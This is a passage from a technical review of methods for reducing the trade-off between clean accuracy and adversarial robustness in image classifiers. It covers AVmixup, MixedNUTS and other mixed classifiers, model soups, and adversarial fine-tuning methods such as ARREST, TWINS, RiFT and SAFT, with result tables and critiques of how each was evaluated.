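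Lee and colleagues justify soft labels with a model in which some fragile features look more reliable in a small training sample than they are. Adversarial training then relies on these features and stops using other weak ones, although giving those some weight would make the classifier more robust on new data. Lee and colleagues argue that soft labels stop the network from optimising to that point.

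The tests used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and 20-step attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The CW attack uses PGD steps with a loss based on the difference between class scores.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD training | 86.88 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| PGD training, true class labelled 80% | 87.28 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
| AVmixup | 93.24 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

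By these figures, AVmixup reduces the clean-accuracy gap from 8.60 to 2.24 points and improves robustness. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy from 61.29% to 74.81% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 25.17% to 38.49%. Few other papers report such large gains on both measures without extra images.

However, AVmixup's lead over PGD training depends heavily on the attack. It falls from 11.89 points under PGD to 6.28 under CW (calculated). Lee and colleagues found that this problem was worse on CIFAR-100 and warned that the method may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training. They checked that attacks computed on other networks were weaker than direct ones, but this rules out only an obvious failure of the gradients.

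Combining AVmixup with Feature Scatter, which chooses perturbations using relationships between images in a batch, gives even less plausible results. The combined CIFAR-10 network has 92.37% clean accuracy and 81.88% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Even RobustBench's leading WRN-94-16 has only 73.71% under AutoAttack. The combined network's accuracy falls to 69.50% under 100-step CW.

On CIFAR-100, the combination is more accurate under a one-step attack (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%). True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must be failing. Lee and colleagues attribute the anomaly to how AVmixup works rather than to a flaw in the attack.

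No AutoAttack evaluation of AVmixup seems to exist. *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023), which presents a later, related method, reprints the original AVmixup accuracies and compares them with its own results under one-step and PGD attacks. It also reports that adapting the official CIFAR-10 code did not reproduce the earlier CIFAR-100 results. Until someone tests AVmixup with AutoAttack, the robustness of the network with the 2.24-point gap will remain unknown.

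### Separate normalisation statistics

Clean and attacked images can also interfere with each other inside the network. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each channel using its mean and spread over the batch. Suppose a channel averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones. In a half-and-half batch, the layer subtracts 3 from every value, which leaves the clean features centred on −1 and the attacked ones on +1. If the layer instead computes separate statistics for clean and attacked images, both are centred on 0, and they can still share all the convolutional weights.

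Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) introduced this arrangement in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and attacked images but classifies test images using the clean statistics. It is designed to raise clean accuracy, not to resist worst-case attacks. It also improves accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* lists 82.9% accuracy for AdvProp on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.3% for standard training.

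Waseda and colleagues, in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training*, use separate statistics for a different purpose, to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. That claim requires measuring both accuracies with the same set of statistics. A network that used the clean statistics for clean images and the adversarial statistics for attacked ones would need information about which images had been altered, as Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network does.

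## Combining a standard model with a robust one

A mixed classifier runs two complete networks, one standard and one robust, on every image, so it doesn't need to know which images an adversary has altered. When the networks disagree, their confidence determines the prediction. Neither network needs retraining, so the standard one can be the most accurate available.

### Averaging the predicted probabilities

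Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. If g_i(x) is the standard network's probability for class i and h_i(x) is the robust network's, the mixture gives

$$f_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

and predicts the class with the highest value. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the robust network's share.

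Suppose α is 0.6 and an attack on a cat picture makes the standard network give "truck" a probability of 100%. The robust network still gives "cat" 80% and "truck" 10%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and "truck" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%, so the attack fails. If the robust network had given only 60% to "cat" and 30% to "truck", the mixture would have given them 36% and 58%, and the attack would have succeeded.

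In the worst case, the standard network adds 1 − α to a wrong class and nothing to the right one. The robust network's probability for the right class y must therefore exceed its probability for every other class i by a margin of

$$h_y - h_i \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At α = 0.6 the margin must be at least two thirds, and at α = 0.9 at least one ninth. Below α = 0.5 it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Bai and colleagues prove that if the robust network keeps this margin under every perturbation within the budget, no attack within that budget can change the mixture's prediction.

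On clean images, the standard network can correct the robust one. If the robust network gives a picture of a cat 45% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", while the standard network gives 99% for "cat", the mixture gives about 64% for "cat". The method therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers and unsure of its mistakes. Adversarially trained networks tend to behave this way, whereas standard networks are often more confident in their mistakes under attack than in their correct answers on clean images.

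Averaging probabilities also limits the damage a fooled network can do, because its contribution can't exceed 1 − α, whereas raw class scores have no such limit. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders in models that process images and text, and found that the weakest encoder limited the robustness of the whole, so including a robust component isn't enough by itself.

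The mixture can keep the robust network's mathematical guarantee in a weaker form. If there is a known bound on how fast the robust network's probabilities change, the mixture's guaranteed radius is proportional to the robust network's margin on the clean image minus (1 − α)/α. With a margin of 0.9 and α = 0.6, the mixture's radius is about a quarter of the robust network's own (calculated).

### A different weight for each image

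A fixed α has to suit both clean and attacked images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) adds a small mixing network that sets α for each image. The mixing network is adapted from a detector of adversarial images, so that it can give the standard network more influence on clean images and the robust network more on attacked ones.

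On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. The robust network in the mixture reached 75.22% and 42.67% by itself, so the mixture gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

The mixing network also gives attackers a new target. Earlier researchers broke a similar detector by attacking it and the classifier together as a single network. Bai and colleagues therefore trained their mixing network on attacks that included an adapted AutoAttack. They found it robust to the kinds of attack it had trained on, but they acknowledge that no training set can cover every attack. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) raises the same concern about text classifiers, where a weighting component that isn't itself robust may favour the less robust models.

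### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed weight but changes how confident each network is. It replaces the standard network's probabilities with 100% for its top class, which leaves its predictions unchanged but prevents it from being more confident under attack than on clean images. When the two networks disagree, the combined model follows the robust one only if the robust network's probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for the standard network's class by more than (1 − α)/α.

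They then transform the robust network's class scores to make clear decisions clearer and doubtful ones more doubtful. They first standardise the scores h(x) for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, written LN(h(x)), and then compute

$$u = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h(x)) + c\big), \qquad h^{M}(x) = s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The shift c determines which scores get suppressed, the power p exaggerates the differences among the rest, and s scales the result before the usual conversion to probabilities.

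| Dataset | s | c | p | α | Required lead (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

With the CIFAR-10 settings, a standardised score of 3 becomes about 58, which makes that class almost certain. If the highest score is only 1.3, several classes must have similarly high scores, and the highest becomes about 0.001. All ten classes then have probabilities very close to 10%, the robust network's lead is below 0.001, and the standard network determines the prediction (calculated). A mixture with α = 0.999 can therefore still use the standard network.

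To choose the settings, Bai and colleagues attacked the robust network on 1,000 images and searched 512 combinations of s, c and p. For each, they set α so that the robust network kept the required margin on 98.5% of the attacked images it classified correctly, or 99% on ImageNet. They chose the combination that left the fewest confident mistakes on clean images. The search itself takes seconds. All three CIFAR-10 settings are at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might find better ones.

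The next table gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, adapted to the mixture where needed, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Standard network (%) | Robust network (%) | MixedNUTS (%) | Change from robust network (points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | +1.92 / −1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | +7.86 / −0.87 |
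| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | +2.56 / −1.06 |

MixedNUTS closes about half of the clean-accuracy gap between its two components on CIFAR-100 and just over a third on the other two datasets (calculated). On CIFAR-100, it uses the same two networks as adaptive smoothing and has 2.13 points lower clean accuracy but 3.08 points higher robust accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 result is a much better trade between clean accuracy and robustness than changing the loss or the budget achieved. The CIFAR-10 result is less clearly better. In the TRADES sweep by Zhang and colleagues, lowering β from 5 to 3 gained 2.10 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.97 points of robustness, although that network started at about 82% clean accuracy, where gains are easier.

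On all three ℓ∞ lists, the smallest gap Bunzel found between a robust model and the best standard model also comes from one of these mixtures. Adaptive smoothing has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 (4.27 points) and, judging by its clean accuracy, on CIFAR-100 (10.87 points). On ImageNet, the doubtful 81.48% accuracy given for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B exactly matches that of MixedNUTS, so the small gap there almost certainly comes from combining two networks.

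### What the second network contributes

Part of the gain comes from extra data. The standard networks in MixedNUTS learned from large additional datasets, and the mixture benefits from that data without adversarial training on it. This is useful in practice, but it means the results in the table don't isolate the effect of mixing.

Bai and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using WRN-34-10 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They mixed a standard network with one trained using TRADES at β = 6, and compared the result with TRADES networks trained at several values of β. MixedNUTS had the best trade-off curve, followed by the mixture without the transformation. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original TRADES network. However, the larger network was trained with the original settings, and Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger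 β, so the comparison may understate what one large network can do.

A mixture runs both networks on every image, so it uses more arithmetic operations than the robust network alone. The increase depends on the size of the standard network and is about 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet (the last two figures are calculated). Bai and colleagues also mention a method that trains a single new network to imitate both components, which removes the extra computation but requires another long training run.

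The additional clean accuracy is also fragile. It comes from images that the standard network gets right and the robust one gets wrong, so an attacker only has to fool the standard network to remove it. A very small perturbation is usually enough. Hou and Liu's standard WRN-28-10 had 25.18% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, so much of the gain would probably disappear at a budget far below 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues more generally that testing at a single budget is fragile. Testing mixtures at several budgets would show how quickly they lose their advantage.

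### Attacking the whole mixture

Testing a mixture by attacking only one of its components can badly overestimate its robustness. The attacker has to make the combined output wrong, and the best perturbation for that may differ from the best one against either network alone. MixedNUTS makes this perturbation harder to find because the standard network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, and the transformation is nearly flat for low scores. A similar problem made MeanSparse seem more robust than it was.

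Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute for the mixture and had the attack follow its gradients. The substitute uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the robust network's transformation. Each perturbed image still has to fool the real mixture. On CIFAR-100, this change lowered accuracy under attack from 42.97% to 41.80%. Without the bypass, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had also found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks missed. It found no such images once the bypass was added, which is a good sign that the gradient-based attacks were working properly.

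A second version of the attack computes its loss from the mixture's real output but still uses the substitute's gradients. Under this version, the mixture's accuracy was 70.08% on CIFAR-10, 41.91% on CIFAR-100 and 58.62% on ImageNet, all within 0.4 points of the results under the first version. The mixture thus kept its reported robustness under two attacks designed for it, but the same researchers designed the defence and both attacks.

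AutoAttack can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a different ensemble defence on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time, while an attack designed for the defence succeeded more than 85%.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack that is well suited to mixtures. It maximises the highest wrong-class probability minus the right class's probability, and a mixture's prediction is wrong when this difference is positive. The attack consistently beat earlier single attacks across leading RobustBench models.

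*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) added its own protection to the ImageNet version of MixedNUTS and to three other robust models, and reports that this can improve robustness further. This is not an independent attempt to break MixedNUTS, and such attempts seem to be rare.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

A model soup combines the networks' weights, so classifying an image takes only one pass through one network. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combine networks with weights θ¹ to θⁿ as

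$$\theta^{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If a connection has a weight of 0.2 in the robust network and 0.6 in the standard one, a soup of three parts robust to one part standard gives that connection a weight of 0.3.

Interpolating between the weights of two networks works only if corresponding weights have similar functions. If one network detects ears in its first channel and wheels in its second, and the other does the reverse, averaging them gives two channels that each respond to a mixture of ears and wheels. Croce and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning copies of one robust network for different purposes. The same kind of interpolation can move a fine-tuned network back towards its pretrained weights.

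On ImageNet, they started from a vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and fine-tuned a copy on unaltered images for up to three epochs. They then averaged the two models' weights in different proportions and tested each average, or soup, with 40 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. As the fine-tuned model's share increased, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell gradually, without the collapse that averaging unrelated networks could cause. Longer fine-tuning improved the fine-tuned model and generally gave better soups.

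The path lets a user choose a balance without retraining, which TRADES doesn't allow. But the experiment doesn't establish that the soups offer a better trade-off, because it didn't compare them with networks trained directly at smaller budgets.

Soups of networks trained against different norms have had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a soup with 90% of its weight on the ℓ∞ network and 10% on a copy fine-tuned for ℓ2 was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the original network. But a soup correctly classified 42.0% of images under all three of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 limits the sum of all the pixel changes), compared with 47.2% for a network trained on the strongest of the three attacks each time.

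An ImageNet soup of one standard and three robust networks reached 82.49% clean accuracy, compared with 82.64% for an independently trained standard network and 76.88% for the robust starting network. However, Croce and colleagues selected this soup for its average accuracy on ImageNet and seven variants of the dataset, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, and don't report its accuracy under adversarial attack. It may have reached high clean accuracy only by losing most of its adversarial robustness.

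## Fine-tuning pretrained classifiers without losing clean accuracy

Most of the networks discussed so far began adversarial training from random weights. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with a network that is already accurate from standard training. It aims to make the network robust while keeping most of that accuracy, which requires further measures.

### How an accurate network loses its accuracy

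In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on images attacked with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 95.37% to 87.54% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0% to 48.74%. The loss of 7.83 points (calculated) is almost the same as the 7.9-point loss Mądry and colleagues found when training from scratch. For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 94.53% to 84.08% and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0% to 45.36%.

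Starting from accurate weights doesn't protect clean accuracy, because the training loss is computed only on attacked images. For example, in Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifiers, adversarial training pushes the weights of pixels weakly correlated with the label towards zero, and would do so even if standard training had made them large.

Something similar seems to happen in deep networks. Suzuki and colleagues compared the features fed into the final classification layer before and after fine-tuning, using the same clean test images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, was 0.753, an angle of about 41 degrees (calculated).

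A network adversarially trained from scratch had a similarity of only 0.255 to the standard network. Suzuki and colleagues take this as evidence that clean and attacked images have different distributions. However, two standard networks with different random starting weights would probably also have low similarity, because they use their channels for different things.

### Holding the features in place

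Suzuki and colleagues' method, ARREST, keeps a frozen copy of the standard network and penalises the fine-tuned one for moving away from its features:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h_{\text{std}}(x)\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here h gives the features of the network being trained, h_std gives those of the frozen copy, and λ is 50. The frozen copy receives the clean image and the network being trained receives the attacked one, so the penalty discourages both drift from the old features and changes caused by the attack. This may be why it also improves robustness.

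The second part of ARREST, noisy replay, measures how far the features of each clean image have drifted. If they have drifted by more than 30 degrees, training replaces the attack on that image with random noise of up to 8/255, which hardly affects the network's prediction. ARREST does this only in the first 10 of the 20 fine-tuning epochs, to limit the loss of robustness.

Using the clean image instead of a noisy one did not raise robust accuracy at all. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that noisy images lie slightly closer to attacked ones, which makes it easier to fit both. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the features of 100 dog pictures, so this explanation is tentative.

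The table shows the effect of each part on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18 (%) | WRN-34-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.53 / 0.00 | 95.37 / 0.00 |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 84.08 / 45.36 | 87.54 / 48.74 |
| With feature penalty | 85.11 / 46.01 | 88.52 / 50.20 |
| With noisy replay | 85.52 / 45.29 | 88.94 / 48.63 |
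| ARREST (both) | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 |

The feature penalty raises both clean and robust accuracy, while noisy replay raises clean accuracy and barely changes robustness. On the WRN-34-10, using both raises clean accuracy by 2.70 points and robust accuracy by 1.46 points over plain fine-tuning. Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same dataset, so the pretrained network is also the baseline for training without attacks. The clean-accuracy gap to that baseline shrinks from 7.83 to 5.13 points (all differences calculated).

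ARREST looks less impressive next to LBGAT, the best earlier method in Suzuki and colleagues' comparison, because it gains clean accuracy but loses nearly as much robustness. LBGAT guides a robust network with the outputs of a standard one. On CIFAR-10, it has 88.22% clean and 52.18% AutoAttack accuracy, so ARREST gains 2.02 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.98 of robustness (calculated). On CIFAR-100, ARREST has 73.05% and 24.32%, against 70.25% and 26.73% for LBGAT. Suzuki and colleagues rank ARREST first partly by the sum of the two accuracies, but its lead in that sum on CIFAR-10 is only 0.04 points.

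ARREST also benefits from more data. With Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images and a loss that includes clean images, it reached 93.17% clean accuracy and 55.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training from scratch on the same images with the same kind of loss gave 91.62% and 54.81%. A standard WRN-28-10 trained on these images had 96.4% clean accuracy, about three points higher than ARREST.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

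ARREST fine-tunes a network on the dataset it was already trained on. A network pretrained on ImageNet, however, can't classify aircraft models or bird species until it is fine-tuned for them, so the baseline for its clean accuracy is the same pretrained network fine-tuned without attacks.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned two standard pretrained transformers on five datasets. A perturbation size of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and at 4/255 the smallest drop was 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy fell below 5%.

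The attack delays learning of the new task. Without attacks, accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks of size 4/255, it began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256 (varied everyday objects), around epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. Longer delays came with lower final clean accuracy.

Ngnawé and colleagues start fine-tuning without perturbations, then steadily raise the perturbation budget to its target. They tested this schedule on six pretrained models and five datasets, with a target of 4/255. Compared with a fixed budget, it raised clean accuracy in all 30 model-dataset pairs and accuracy under attack in 21 (counted from their results).

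With Swin, a transformer, the schedule raised clean accuracy on cars from 60.20% to 84.70% and accuracy under attack from 29.70% to 43.20%. On dog breeds, clean accuracy rose from 61.89% to 72.70%, but accuracy under attack fell from 26.89% to 24.32%. Much of the loss on new tasks therefore comes from poor training that a better schedule can fix, although in nine of the 30 cases the schedule raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat.

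### Keeping the pretrained statistics

Another way to avoid a poor start is to use a network that is already robust. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially trained ResNet-50s on a dataset of 200 bird species with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Starting from random weights, the network reached 12.38% clean accuracy and 3.73% accuracy under ten-step PGD. A standard ImageNet network reached 53.30% and 19.68%, and one adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 reached 65.74% and 26.60%. The budget was fixed throughout training, so varying it on a schedule might have reduced the standard network's disadvantage.

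TWINS starts from a robust network pretrained on ImageNet and preserves its batch-normalisation statistics, the mean and spread of each channel. It uses two networks that share all their weights. The frozen network normalises with the ImageNet statistics, and the adaptive network normalises with those of the current batch.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 on ImageNet, but has a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 on the new images. The frozen network turns a value of 7 into 5, and the adaptive one turns it into 1. Each network trains on half of every batch, and the shared weights have to work for both. Unlike in AdvProp, all the training images are attacked. Only the adaptive network classifies test images.

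The next table compares TWINS with plain adversarial fine-tuning starting from the same network, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning (%) | TWINS (%) | Change (points, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.81 / 47.56 | 91.56 / 48.99 | +1.75 / +1.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.02 / 24.93 | 70.95 / 26.06 | +1.93 / +1.13 |
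| Caltech-256 | 75.31 / 43.39 | 76.92 / 42.43 | +1.61 / −0.96 |
| Bird species | 65.51 / 23.25 | 67.89 / 21.89 | +2.38 / −1.36 |
| Dog breeds | 59.50 / 11.90 | 65.25 / 13.95 | +5.75 / +2.05 |

Clean accuracy rises on every dataset, but robustness falls on two. The average gain in robust accuracy is 0.46 points (calculated), well below the 1.21 points that Liu and colleagues report in their main results, which use the more robust of two runs for each method.

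The comparison is fairer when both methods are equally robust, as they happened to be in one of the paper's experiments. With a different setting for weight decay, which penalises large weights, TWINS and plain fine-tuning both had 26.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. TWINS had 70.74% clean accuracy, 2.82 points (calculated) higher than plain fine-tuning's 67.92%.

The choice of pretrained network matters about as much as the fine-tuning method. When Liu and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pretrained with a perturbation bound of 8/255 instead of 4/255, plain fine-tuning reached 69.93% clean accuracy and 27.71% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. TWINS reached 70.72% and 26.73% in the corresponding run with the 4/255 network.

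The ImageNet network has no clean accuracy on these tasks to compare against, and Liu and colleagues report only a restricted baseline trained without attacks. They froze the robust network's weights, trained a new classification layer on clean images and updated the normalisation statistics. This baseline reached 92.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 77.92% on CIFAR-100 and 81.41% on Caltech-256, but only 0.67%, 1.00% and 21.01% under ten-step PGD. TWINS is 0.55, 6.97 and 4.49 points less accurate than the baseline on clean images (calculated from the averages in the table). Fine-tuning all the weights without attacks would probably give higher clean accuracy, so the true gaps are likely larger.

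Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty on feature drift, much like the one in ARREST. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They suspect the penalty interfered with learning the new task. That would explain why the penalty helps in ARREST, where the old features come from the same images and classes.

The pretrained statistics contribute to the gains, since replacing them with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. TWINS still sometimes beat plain fine-tuning without them, so part of the benefit must come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues point to larger and steadier gradients, which also reduce overfitting late in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 2.86 points between the best and final epochs with plain fine-tuning, and by 0.52 points with TWINS.

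### Fine-tuning one layer of a robust network

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, RiFT, takes a network that has finished adversarial training and fine-tunes one layer on clean images to recover some accuracy. It chooses the layer that matters least for robustness, using a score called module robust criticality:

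$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\| \,\le\, 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|} R(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - R(\theta)$$

R is the loss on attacked images, and Δθ_i changes only the weights of layer i, by at most a tenth of their overall size. The score is the largest increase in R that such a change can cause. To save time, Zhu and colleagues attack the images once and then search for the worst weight change by gradient ascent.

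The layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 differ in how much changing them can harm robustness. In the second of the network's four stages, the worst change to one layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In the last stage, the worst change to another layer raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to nearly zero.

RiFT fine-tunes the lowest-scoring layer for ten epochs, then averages the old and new weights as in a model soup, except that the two networks differ in only one layer. It chooses α, the share of the new weights in the average, to maximize clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

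Zhu and colleagues trained each of RiFT's starting networks from scratch on the target dataset, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, both averaged over three runs.

| Network | Stage | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Before | 81.46 / 53.63 | 57.10 / 30.15 | 49.10 / 23.28 |
| | After RiFT | 83.44 / 53.65 | 58.74 / 30.17 | 50.61 / 23.34 |
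| ResNet-34 | Before | 84.23 / 55.31 | 58.67 / 30.50 | 50.96 / 24.27 |
| | After RiFT | 85.41 / 55.34 | 60.88 / 30.58 | 52.54 / 24.37 |
| WRN-34-10 | Before | 87.41 / 55.40 | 62.35 / 31.66 | 52.78 / 26.07 |
| | After RiFT | 87.89 / 55.41 | 64.56 / 31.64 | 55.31 / 26.17 |

Clean accuracy rises by 0.48 to 2.53 points at equal robustness. However, robustness is equal largely because the rule for choosing α requires it, and only under ten-step PGD, a fairly weak attack. AutoAttack might reveal a drop in robustness that PGD misses. Zhu and colleagues also chose their checkpoints by test accuracy, which can make gains of this size look slightly larger than they are.

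The choice of which layer to fine-tune mainly protects robustness. Fine-tuning every layer of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave 83.56% clean accuracy, about the same as RiFT, but 52.66% robust accuracy, about a point lower than RiFT. Fine-tuning the five lowest-scoring layers together did no better, with 83.70% clean and 52.35% robust accuracy. The score measures each layer with the others unchanged, so it can't predict the effect of changing several at once.

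RiFT improves clean accuracy less in models trained with some other losses. It raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.54% to 81.87%, with robust accuracy almost unchanged at 53.30%. With the squared-error loss of Pang and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 84.20% to 85.65% and robust accuracy from 54.59% to 54.62%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these gains contradict Tsipras and colleagues' claim that accurate and robust classifiers need fundamentally different features. The gains show that adversarial training had left room to improve clean accuracy, but they are too small to settle whether the features must differ. Zhu and colleagues put the clean accuracy of a standard WRN-34-10 at around 95%, about seven points above the adversarially trained network after RiFT. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 is still 11.65 points below Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18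 (calculated).

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) applies a similar layer score to pretrained encoders, networks that turn images into features for other tasks. After adversarial training, it uses clean images to fine-tune the layers that contribute least to robustness.

### Updating a small share of the weights

If robustness depends on only part of a network, adversarial fine-tuning could update that part and leave the rest at its pretrained values. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found that retraining only the later layers isn't enough, because the vulnerability originates in the early ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) also finds that adversarial fine-tuning changes the early layers of CLIP, a model that links images and text. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial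 Training* (2022) finds that updating only the batch-normalisation layers of a standard network gives some robustness under AutoAttack at 8/255, but less than full adversarial training.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, select individual weights throughout the network. Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training and records how strongly the loss on attacked images pulls on each weight:

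$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)|\,\big]$$

SAFT then trains only the 5% of weights with the highest scores, leaving the others at their pretrained values. In transformers, it chooses these weights only from the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. For ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.2 million parameters, it updates 3.1 million, or 3.6%.

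The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At the rank of 32 used here, LoRA trains 49,152 numbers for a 768 × 768 matrix instead of all 589,824 weights (calculated). It can adjust the whole matrix, but only in a limited number of directions, whereas SAFT can change each selected weight freely.

All the networks compared started from standard pretraining on ImageNet, and training used PGD at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. The "no attacks" column gives the pretrained network's accuracy on the target dataset, although the paper doesn't explain how that network was fitted to each task.

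| Dataset and network | No attacks (%) | All weights (%) | LoRA (%) | SAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 96.26 / 0.00 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 94.49 / 0.00 | 83.09 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 38.47 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 87.26 / 0.00 | 72.00 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 33.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 86.10 / 0.00 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
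| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.94 / 0.00 | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT beats LoRA on both measures in four of the five rows. On Tiny-ImageNet, the exception, its clean accuracy is 1.13 points lower but its robustness is 9.45 points higher (calculated). DoRA, an improved version of LoRA, reached 80.16% clean and 40.29% AutoAttack accuracy with ViT-B on CIFAR-10, also below SAFT.

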